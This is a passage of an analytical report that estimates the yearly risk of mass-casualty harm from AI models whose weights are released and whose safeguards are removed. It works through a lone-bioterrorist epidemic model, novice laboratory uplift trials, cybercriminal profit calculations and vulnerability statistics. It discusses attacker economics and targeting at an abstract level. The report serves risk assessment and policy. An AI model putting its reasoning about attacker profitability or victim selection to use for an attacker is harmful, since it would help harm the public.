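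The critics have the better case when a government is deciding which target to guard, because attackers can respond in ways that cancel most of the benefit. Their objection is weaker when a developer is deciding whether a release is tolerable, because the developer has to judge how likely an attack is anyway. Giving that judgement as a number with wide error bars lets other people see and dispute it.

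### What a clean record is worth

Supporters of open weights could point out that thousands of safeguard-removed models are in circulation and that no disaster has followed. The public record seems to bear this out, at least for terrorism: in October 2026 the Belfer Center still treated the first major AI-enabled attack as a future event. Suppose, then, that nobody has traced a mass-casualty event to any of the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted, and that each has been available for one year. The 95% upper bound on the rate is

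$$\frac{3}{3{,}471} \approx 0.09\% \text{ per model-year}$$

Even a risk this small adds up, because modifiers were publishing about 338 originals a month, or 4,056 a year. If each is also available for a year, the clean record is still consistent with about 3.5 mass-casualty events a year.

The one-year assumption is slightly pessimistic, because by December 2026 the 3,471 models had been out for about a year and a half on average. Using that figure lowers the limit to around 2.3 events a year. Including the older models still in circulation would raise the limit again.

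The number of models turns out to matter very little, because it appears in both the past record and the forecast. What matters is how much exposure grows:

$$\text{events permitted} = 3 \times \frac{\text{future exposure}}{\text{past exposure}}$$

If exposure stays constant, a year with no events is consistent with a rate of up to three events a year, whether there are 3,000 models or three million. Lowering that limit to one event a century would take 300 years without an event.

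The true rate may be well below the upper bound, and even close to zero. The record is evidence against any claim that models with their safeguards removed would cause ten mass-casualty events a year. But it can't distinguish a rate of one a decade from one a century, and most of the serious disagreement is about rates in that range.

Model-years are also a poor measure of exposure, since a model that people use only for role-play creates no real opportunity for a mass-casualty attack. Serious attempts would be a better measure, but nobody knows how many there have been. If only ten people had seriously tried, and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%. An absence of successful attacks can mean that attacks are hard or that hardly anyone has tried, and it is much less reassuring in the second case if attempts become more common.

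Investigators might also fail to trace an attack to a modified model. Everyone would notice the deaths, but the attacker may have deleted the model or used it only for planning. If investigators would trace only half of such attacks to a model, the limit doubles to about seven events a year.

Rising capability weakens the record further, because weaker models are the wrong reference class for stronger ones. A year of harmless use of gpt-oss would be weak evidence about Kimi K3, which is much better at hacking. Suppose that only 5% of the past exposure, or about 174 model-years, came from models as capable as next year's. The upper bound for such models is then 1.7% per model-year, and 4,056 of them could cause up to 70 events a year without contradicting the record. Nobody expects anything near 70, so this limit is too high to be useful. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such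 as the number of people who want to carry out an attack and the obstacles they would face.

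## From numbers of people to yearly risk: a model of lone bioterrorists

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, has made the fullest estimate of a catastrophic risk from the number of people who might cause it. Righetti estimates how likely lone attackers are to start an epidemic, and how much more likely this would become if AI could coach beginners through the work. A "lone" attacker can be up to five people acting without orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. An outbreak of a transmissible disease counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

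The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so it covers only part of the biological risk from AI. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances more.

### Six factors and three groups

The model multiplies six factors:

- **Actors (*A*)**: the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to equip a laboratory.
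- **Laboratory success (*L*)**: the share of them who could recreate a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- **Operational success (*O*)**: the share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- **Radicalisation (*R*)**: the share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of effort.
- **Escalation (*E*)**: the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
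- **Deaths (*D*)**: the number of people an epidemic would kill.

The first four factors differ between three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else who could afford a laboratory. The yearly chance of an epidemic is the sum over the groups, and multiplying it by *D* gives the expected deaths:

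$$P = E \times \sum_{\text{groups}} A \times L \times O \times R$$

This is the basic risk equation in more detail. *A* and *R* give the number of attempts, *L*, *O* and *E* give the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the harm from each success.

### Where the numbers come from

The number of actors has the best evidence. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 years' worth of graduates, fewer than a full working life because the field used to be smaller and old skills go out of date. About 60% of these people could afford a laboratory, and the world has about 3.5 times as many of them as the United States:

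$$2{,}600 \times 16 \times 0.6 \times 3.5 \approx 87{,}000$$

After a comparison with private estimates, the model uses 150,000. Similar reasoning gives 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people.

Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. The chance of success depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Past terrorist plots, a survey of forecasters, and studies of diets and New Year's resolutions suggest that about half of people drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

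The survey's median answers gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Weighting these by the share of people who stop at each stage gives an average of about 1%:

$$(0.16 \times 0.8\%) + (0.08 \times 3.5\%) + (0.08 \times 7\%) \approx 1\%$$

More than half of the successes come from the 8% who last a year. To make a big difference to novices, AI would therefore have to speed them up a lot in the first three to six months, before most of them quit. In the model, a biology PhD has a 20% chance of laboratory success, and anyone without a science degree has about a 0.1% chance.

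To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti looked at records of terrorism and other crimes. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which ten (21%) succeeded. A rough calculation with four difficult steps, each with a 30% chance of failure, gives a similar success rate of 24%.

These figures describe attackers in general, but the model requires the rate among people who have succeeded in the laboratory. Such people are probably unusually capable or determined, which would also help them with the other obstacles. Suppose that 1% of novices succeed in the laboratory and 20% of all novices could manage the operational side. If the two were unrelated, 0.2% would succeed at both. If half of those who succeed in the laboratory could manage the operational side, 0.5% would succeed at both. Righetti adjusts for this correlation by judgement instead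 of adding a formal term, and does so inconsistently. The adjusted rate for novices is 50% in the text, 26% in the detailed tables and 33% in the summary table. The rate for PhDs is about 67%.

The summary table also describes operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the text and the arithmetic, the same percentages are the share who get through, which must be what Righetti meant. Taking the label literally would cut the PhDs' share of the total baseline risk from about 70% to 36%, but the slip is easy to miss because the total would hardly change.

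### How many people would try?

Radicalisation has the weakest evidence. Righetti compares four methods, each giving a number of attempts per million people per year.

**Past cases.** A database records 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had science degrees. A separate review of cases found about two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could. Roughly 7 million American science graduates could afford a laboratory, which gives about 200 million person-years over 30 years. Two cases in that period is a rate of 0.01 per million person-years. If the cases came from the whole world, the population would be closer to 20 million, and the rate would be about a third as high.

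**Other violence.** Righetti guesses that attempts to start an epidemic are about as frequent as plots to assassinate American presidents, and puts the number of those plots at 32 in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. Americans have lived roughly 20 billion person-years since 1945, so the 400 million presumably refers to a much smaller group with the relevant skills. If so, the method requires assuming that this group would make as many attempts to start an epidemic as there are assassination plots in the whole country.

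**Extreme beliefs.** Multiplying the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million. Righetti treats this as a lower limit because it covers only three ideologies, and people can have other motives.

Survey forecasts for science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million. Some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question, so Righetti treats the forecasts as an upper limit.

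The model uses a rate of 0.03 per million for science graduates, which is between the result from past cases and the result from other violence. It uses 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, who are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work, and 0.01 per million for everyone else. The rates for science graduates and biology PhDs could be ten times too high or too low.

These rates may be too high. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, the rates imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in 30 years. The database has only 13 cases, and some of them involve agents that can't cause an epidemic. But a person who gives up after six weeks may never be noticed. Some experts told Righetti that the number of people in the United States who intend to use ricin, a poison, was more than 30 times the number of public incidents.

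The last two factors are the same for all groups. Righetti puts the chance of escalation at 20%, after multiplying rough probabilities that a suitable known virus exists, that the attacker chooses it and that it spreads. Forecasters split into two camps on whether such a virus exists. The average of 2.5 million deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics and depends heavily on the few largest.

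### The shift from experts to novices

Righetti's main scenario supposes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus in a three-month laboratory trial. It also supposes that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at seven out of nine. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

The table shows the model's point estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes them.

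| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

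Adding the groups gives a total risk of about 0.17% a year before AI help and 1.4% after it, or one epidemic in about 580 years and one in about 73. Righetti's simulations, which draw each factor from a range of plausible values, give slightly lower medians of 0.15% and 1.05%. Using an operational rate of 26% for novices would give totals of 0.16% before AI help and 1.1% after it, while 50% would give 0.20% and 2.0%.

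Biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk before the uplift but only 18% after it, while science graduates' share rises from 23% to 63%. A PhD who attacks is still about seven times as likely to cause an epidemic as a science graduate who does, but there are more than 130 science graduates for every PhD. A worst-actor test that measured only how much AI helps experts would capture about a tenth of the added risk.

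In the simulations, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises sevenfold. The risk grows more slowly because the newly capable people are less likely to want to attack than the biologists who were already capable.

Righetti keeps the operational rates the same with AI, assuming that two effects roughly cancel. AI raises the rates by improving plans, but the novices who succeed in the laboratory only with AI's help are less exceptional than the few who would have succeeded without it, so they are worse at everything else.

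Nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption about motivation. If AI improved laboratory success but nobody became more willing to attack, the total would be 0.81%. The rest of the increase comes from doubling the radicalisation rate for everyone without a biology doctorate, on the reasoning that more people will try something if they think it will work. That reasoning is plausible, but a laboratory trial can't test it.

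### How uncertain the estimate is

The 90% credible interval, the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated results, runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year before the uplift and from 0.15% to about 13% after it. The same unknowns, especially the number of people who would try, affect both results, so if the true baseline is near the top of its range, the risk after uplift is probably near the top too. The relative increase is therefore less uncertain than either yearly risk, and the overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

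Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year before the uplift (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% after it (0.1% to 3.3%). The experts expected AI to produce about 350,000 capable people, compared with 981,000 in the model.

The reviewers' medians are fairly close to Righetti's, but this is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced their answers. They also disagreed a great deal with each other, and on several factors one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

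The headline figures for deaths, about 2,000 a year before the uplift and 14,000 after it, are also medians. Expected harm is the mean, which is higher because a few simulations produce enormous losses. If the baseline results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), their 90% interval of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies a mean of about 9,000. The median after the uplift would also understate the mean. The mean is the right figure for comparing the harm of a release with its benefits.

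### Testing novices in a laboratory

When Righetti built the model, no public trial had measured how well novices do this kind of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large one, and Righetti is one of its two senior authors. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and the other 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were switched off.

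Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) without it. A standard calculation puts the true effect of AI between a ten-percentage-point decrease and a seven-point increase in the completion rate. This is evidence that models from mid-2025 did not provide the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, at least on these tasks. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. It had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the tasks.

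AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew human cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

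*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. A developer who entered that gain into the risk model as a fourfold increase in laboratory success would probably overstate the risk. In the laboratory trial, the AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, which a novice would struggle to notice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

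If AI multiplied laboratory success by 1.4 for everyone without a biology doctorate, and changed nothing else, the model's yearly risk would rise from 0.17% to 0.20%. With a multiplier of 2.62, the top of the range, it would rise to 0.26%. Both are far below the 1.4% in the main scenario.

The model uses a 1% success rate for science graduates without AI. Replacing it with the trial's 6.6% would more than double the baseline risk, to 0.40%. But the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, were paid to keep coming and practised the stages separately. They also produced a virus that is easier to make than the viruses of concern. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, and most would give up sooner.

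Righetti adds the trial's ten percentage points directly to the average success rate. This might make the estimate too high, because only about a third of would-be attackers would keep going for the three months that the trial assumes. However, the few who carry on for a year would have much longer to benefit from AI than anyone in a trial.

The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

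Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate outbreak risk if a later trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift would roughly double their estimate. Risk responds more strongly to laboratory success in Righetti's model, partly because the model covers only lone attackers. The forecasters were judging all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, and coaching novices would hardly affect the risk of such accidents.

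The trial is a weaker guide to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable, but a reasonable guide to what released weights could do for novices when it ended. OpenAI published gpt-oss that same August, and in OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss without its refusals did about as well in biology as o3, one of the models in the trial.

### What releasing the weights would change

Righetti's scenario assumes that nobody has added safeguards in response to the new capability, so it fits a model with its safeguards removed better than a hosted model with them in place. The marginal risk of releasing the weights, compared with hosting the same model, depends on which factors the hosted model's safeguards affect.

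Laboratory success is the most obvious. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions in a test of molecular biology methods, although it outscored the other models on the ones it answered. A modified copy of an equally capable open model would answer nearly all of them. Safeguards can't block everything, though, because much of the necessary skill is ordinary laboratory technique. Zhang and colleagues found that novices benefited despite the safeguards on existing models.

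Suppose that a hosted model raises science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 3%, and the same model without safeguards raises it to 11%. With everything else at its baseline value, the yearly risk would be 0.25% if the developer hosted the model and 0.57% if it released the weights. The marginal risk of the release is therefore 0.32 percentage points a year. Comparing the release with a world without the model would give 0.40 points, but that figure includes risk from help that people could have got from the hosted model.

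Releasing weights could also make operational success more likely, because the model can answer questions about planning and the developer loses the chance to notice a plot and alert the police. Capability tests won't measure this loss of monitoring, since it doesn't depend on how good the model's answers are.

It is unclear how much releasing an AI model would affect radicalisation. A model that never refuses might make an attack seem more feasible, or encourage somebody who is already considering one. But if hosted models have already convinced people that AI makes such attacks easier, releasing another may not change many minds. No trial has measured this effect, even though the risk model's result is as sensitive to radicalisation as to laboratory success.

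The number of actors stays the same, because a model doesn't give anyone a degree or the money for a laboratory. Escalation and deaths depend on the virus and on how well governments respond, so coaching novices to make known viruses doesn't change them. In a further scenario where AI can help discover more dangerous viruses, Righetti raises both, escalation to 30% and average deaths to 10 million. The simulated risk of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3% a year, but median yearly deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

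Hosting a model also gives its developer time to correct a mistaken estimate. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors proposes running similar trials about twice a year, so that developers can tighten the safeguards on their hosted models if a trial finds a large uplift. The same author acknowledges that this approach fails for releases that nobody can roll back. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. A developer that wants to publish weights will therefore usually have to rely on trials of older models and guess how much more uplift its own model would give.

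## Attackers who must make a profit: the case of cybercrime

Most cybercriminals, unlike a lone bioterrorist, expect to make money, and they abandon methods that cost more than they earn. Much of the harm that is technically possible online therefore never happens. For the same reason, a cheaper tool can make an attack profitable for many people at once.

### Why most internet users escape harm

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argued that internet users suffer far less harm than they would if attackers always found and used the weakest point in a person's defences. Security engineers have traditionally assumed that attackers do this, which amounts to the worst-actor framing applied to a single victim. The paper cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. If criminals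 exploited every weakness like these, most people would regularly lose their accounts, but estimates from the time suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Two billion people used the internet, and there were nowhere near two billion criminals to study them one by one. Criminals who want money try one method on thousands or millions of strangers instead. They don't know in advance who will fall for it, so the successes have to pay for the failures. The method is worth using only if, on average,

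$$p \times G > C$$

As in the basic risk equation, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. *G* is what the criminal gains from a success, and *C* is the cost of an attempt. The gain can be much smaller than the harm to the victim, so the condition helps predict which attacks will happen but not how much damage they will do.

Suppose a fraud pays $1,000 and succeeds once in 2,000 tries, so it earns an average of $0.50 a try. A criminal who tries it a million times loses $500,000 if each try costs $1, but profits by $300,000 if each costs $0.20.

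Florêncio and Herley apply this reasoning to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do so, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these three probabilities are independent, a criminal gets into one account for every million people attacked. If the account holds $100, the average gain is a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. Other criminals can use the same trick, and they will all get into the same account. If 100 of them share the money, each gains a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

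Careless people are therefore safer than their own habits would make them. Weak passwords are weak in different ways, so no single guess works often enough for an attacker to make a profit.

Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that *C* also has to include the cost of finding victims and of turning account access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use a mule only once or twice before the bank notices. If the supply of mules limits bank fraud, a model that makes passwords easier to steal will add little fraud unless it also helps recruit mules.

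This evidence is old, and some of the obstacles have weakened. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has grown into a large business, and victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, so no bank can reverse the payment. Attackers still need to make a profit, but more kinds of attack are now profitable.

### How a cheaper tool can bring in a crowd

Because these criminals attack only when they expect a profit, a small change in cost can greatly change the number of attackers. Suppose that 100 skilled criminals could carry out the fraud above for $0.40 a try, and 5,000 less skilled ones for $0.80. At an average gain of $0.50 a try, only the 100 skilled criminals would profit. If somebody then released a model that halved everyone's costs, all 5,100 would profit. The number of potential attackers would grow 51-fold, even though the model didn't raise the success rate. The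 new attackers would also start at about the same time, so their attacks would not be independent of one another.

The actual increase would probably be smaller, because newcomers compete for the same victims and attract the attention of banks. Once the average gain fell below $0.40, the less skilled group would lose money and start to leave. Some newcomers may also have given up another kind of crime, in which case total crime would rise by less than fraud.

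Criminals also ignore profitable methods when they have better ones. Florêncio and Herley describe an attack that made European payment terminals accept a stolen card without the correct PIN. Thieves had little reason to use it, because the terminals also accepted American cards that needed no PIN. Similarly, a released model that makes a new kind of attack possible may add little crime if an older kind still pays more.

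### SaferAI's method

In practice, nobody knows the costs and gains of thousands of criminals, so analysts have to estimate how AI changes their behaviour. SaferAI published a way of doing this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, the researchers' categories gave 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set of plausible and mostly familiar ones.
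2. Break each scenario into the four quantities of the basic risk equation, and divide the chance of success into the stages of the attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, from statistics, past cases and expert advice.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if criminals had a model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
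6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, combine them, and report the resulting spread of yearly damage.

To check the third step, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three falsified values. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and one scenario.

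The fifth step is the weakest, because nobody has data linking a test score to the number of people who commit a crime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, asked experts about a single stage, the creation of working malware by a criminal group. The experts were told to assume that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They estimated a 30% to 35% chance with the models of the time, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles in the test. The experts disagreed widely.

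The full cyber study used two tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers online and revised them privately.

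This took so much work that Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight scenarios. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

To check how well this worked, they also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than those of the nine humans, possibly only because all five simulated experts were the same model given different descriptions. If the humans were right, the model's estimates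 for the other eight scenarios probably understate the risk AI adds.

### What the nine scenarios found

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven, expected yearly damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two tests, and that estimate may be the better guide to the models of late 2026.

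The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the damage. Some of the simulated experts said that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the ranges they gave. The estimates without AI had wide ranges that included some very large values, which raised their averages. For attacks with AI, the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even when the best guess barely moved. I wouldn't treat either result as evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

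The number of attackers contributed most to the increases in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage contributed most in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that others could see where they disagree. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Some predictions can also be checked. For example, one scenario implies that each attacker would carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI could solve all of BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice.

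Two omissions matter particularly for released weights. The first is that the method doesn't formally link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect that more people would attack if success became more likely. Experts may allow for this in their answers, but the simulation can't produce the sudden arrival of 5,000 fraudsters in the example above unless the estimates already include it.

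The scenarios also assume that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, either by tricking a closed model or by modifying an open one. The results therefore fit released weights reasonably well, but they don't measure how much more dangerous a release is than hosting. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the results by the chance that an attacker gets full access. If this chance were 40% for a hosted model and 100% for released weights, and nothing else differed, 60% of the damage that AI adds after a release would come from the decision to release.

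### What the 2026 vulnerability figures can show

AI has recently greatly increased the number of known software vulnerabilities (flaws that could let an attacker in). Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 had been newly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. It cited the security company VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

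A steady share of a doubled total would still mean twice as many exploited flaws. Direct counts have risen more slowly than that:

- Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose 37%.
- Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds.
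- VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in six months. An annual review by VulnCheck (2026) had found 884 in the whole of 2025, so the rate rose by about 12%.

The widely quoted exploitation rates also need careful interpretation. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. VulnCheck's count of 884 is more than twice as high because it also includes many older flaws that attackers started using that year.

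These figures fit the profit argument. A criminal needs a few cheap and reliable ways into other people's computers, and the hundredth adds very little. Another possible explanation is that defenders have so far found most of the new flaws and reported them for repair. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a restricted model to secure their software, had produced more than 23,000 findings by mid-2026. Only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had used one of them. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By September, Google's researchers thought attackers were getting better at using AI to study published repairs and attack anyone who hadn't installed them.

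We can learn little about released weights from this evidence. The counts don't show which model, if any, an attacker used, and the Glasswing model was closed. The counts also exclude undetected attacks and crimes such as phishing that may need no software flaw. Each vulnerability counts once, however many victims it has, so the damage could double without changing the count. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws published in October. To estimate the effect of a release, investigators would have to identify the models that attackers used and judge whether those attackers could have succeeded with other tools.

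### States and ideological attackers

Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who know their victims, who act out of revenge or curiosity, or who pursue one target persistently. The old assumption about the weakest point is sound for an attacker with a single target, because that attacker can keep looking for it and doesn't need the same method to work on anyone else.

States are the clearest case of attackers who don't need to make a profit. A spy agency wants documents and pays for them from a budget, so it can keep attacking a ministry for years without earning anything. Limited staff restricts how many targets it can attack, but a high cost per attack won't protect the most important ones. The worst-actor framing suits those targets well. It is hard to tell from the available figures how AI has changed such attacks. VulnCheck's annual review linked 13% fewer new vulnerabilities to named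 state groups in 2025, although the number linked to China rose. Such counts also depend on investigators working out who was responsible.

An ideological attacker may value success more than any amount of money. Herley notes that the profit condition sets no limit if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, but such an attacker can still run out of money. Somebody with $2,000 can make 2,000 attempts at $1 each, or 10,000 at $0.20. If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, they average one success at the higher price and five at the lower. The price drop that made the fraud profitable therefore also makes this attacker five times as harmful.

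An estimate that covers both kinds of attacker therefore needs two calculations. For criminals, the analyst estimates how many people would find the attack profitable. For ideological attackers, the analyst estimates the number of attempts from how many such people there are and how much they can spend. A high cost can make the attack unprofitable for every criminal, but it only reduces the number of ideological attempts.

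### When AI can give every victim personal attention

Ordinary people are protected in large part by the cost of studying them individually. Mass phishing costs little more for a million people than for a thousand, but an attack that requires research on each victim costs about a thousand times as much for the larger group. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains that targeted attackers therefore need wealth to be easy to see and concentrated among a few people.

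Such victims are hard to pick out. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the criminal must find signs that are about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

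AI could make this selection unnecessary by making research on each victim very cheap. But cutting the cost of a single weak method may not make it profitable. If a model could look up dogs' names for one cent per person, researching a million people would cost $10,000 and, on Florêncio and Herley's figures, open one account containing $100. The price would have to fall another hundredfold for the attacker to break even.

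An AI agent that looks for each person's particular weakness is more worrying. People who are careless in different ways protect each other only while a criminal has to use the same method on everybody. Suppose an agent costs $1 per person, gets into 20% of accounts, and takes $100 from one in ten of those. The criminal receives an average of $2 per person, so the attack is profitable even though no single method would have been. A criminal with released weights could run such an agent without a developer noticing the pattern and closing the criminal's account.

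The computing for more elaborate attacks is already cheap. At the prices AISI found for its long simulated attack, an attacker who succeeded once in 100 tries with GLM-5.2 would need to make $4,600 from each success to cover the computing. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the attacker would need to make $119, if that model succeeded as often. At the lower price, a small business that was never worth a skilled criminal's time could become a reasonable target.

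Banks and payment companies can still make the attack unprofitable, because their checks apply however the criminal got in. Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may be a better investment for a bank than new ways to secure customers' accounts. If the bank blocked enough of the agent's transfers that only one opened account in 50 paid out, the average gain would fall from $2 to $0.40 per person, and the attack would lose money again.

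## Why modifiers are not independent of one another

The basic risk equation gives the average number of successful attacks per year, but not the chance that a year passes without any. That chance depends on whether attackers' outcomes are independent. People who modify released weights start from the same few models and share their results, so they often succeed or fail together.

### The chance of at least one event

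Klotz's formula for laboratory escapes works for people too. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of causing a harmful event this year, and nobody's result affects anyone else's, the chance of at least one event is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance each, *P* is 63%.

Now suppose that these people belong to ten groups of 100, and everyone in a group uses the same derivative and the same plan, so they all succeed or all fail. There are now only ten independent chances, and *P* falls to about 1%. The expected number of events is still one, because in the rare year when a group succeeds, 100 events occur.

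Correlation therefore changes how the events are spread over the years but not their average number. Expected harm also stays the same if each event does the same damage regardless of the others, but that isn't always true. A hundred simultaneous attacks on hospitals might do far more than 100 times the damage of one, while 100 thieves who guess the same password can steal no more from the account than one thief could.

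Correlation also makes a year without events less informative. If 1,000 independent people cause no event, the rule of three puts the upper bound on each person's chance of causing one at 0.3%. If they belong to ten groups, the analyst has only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent actors that *k* correlated ones are worth:

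$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

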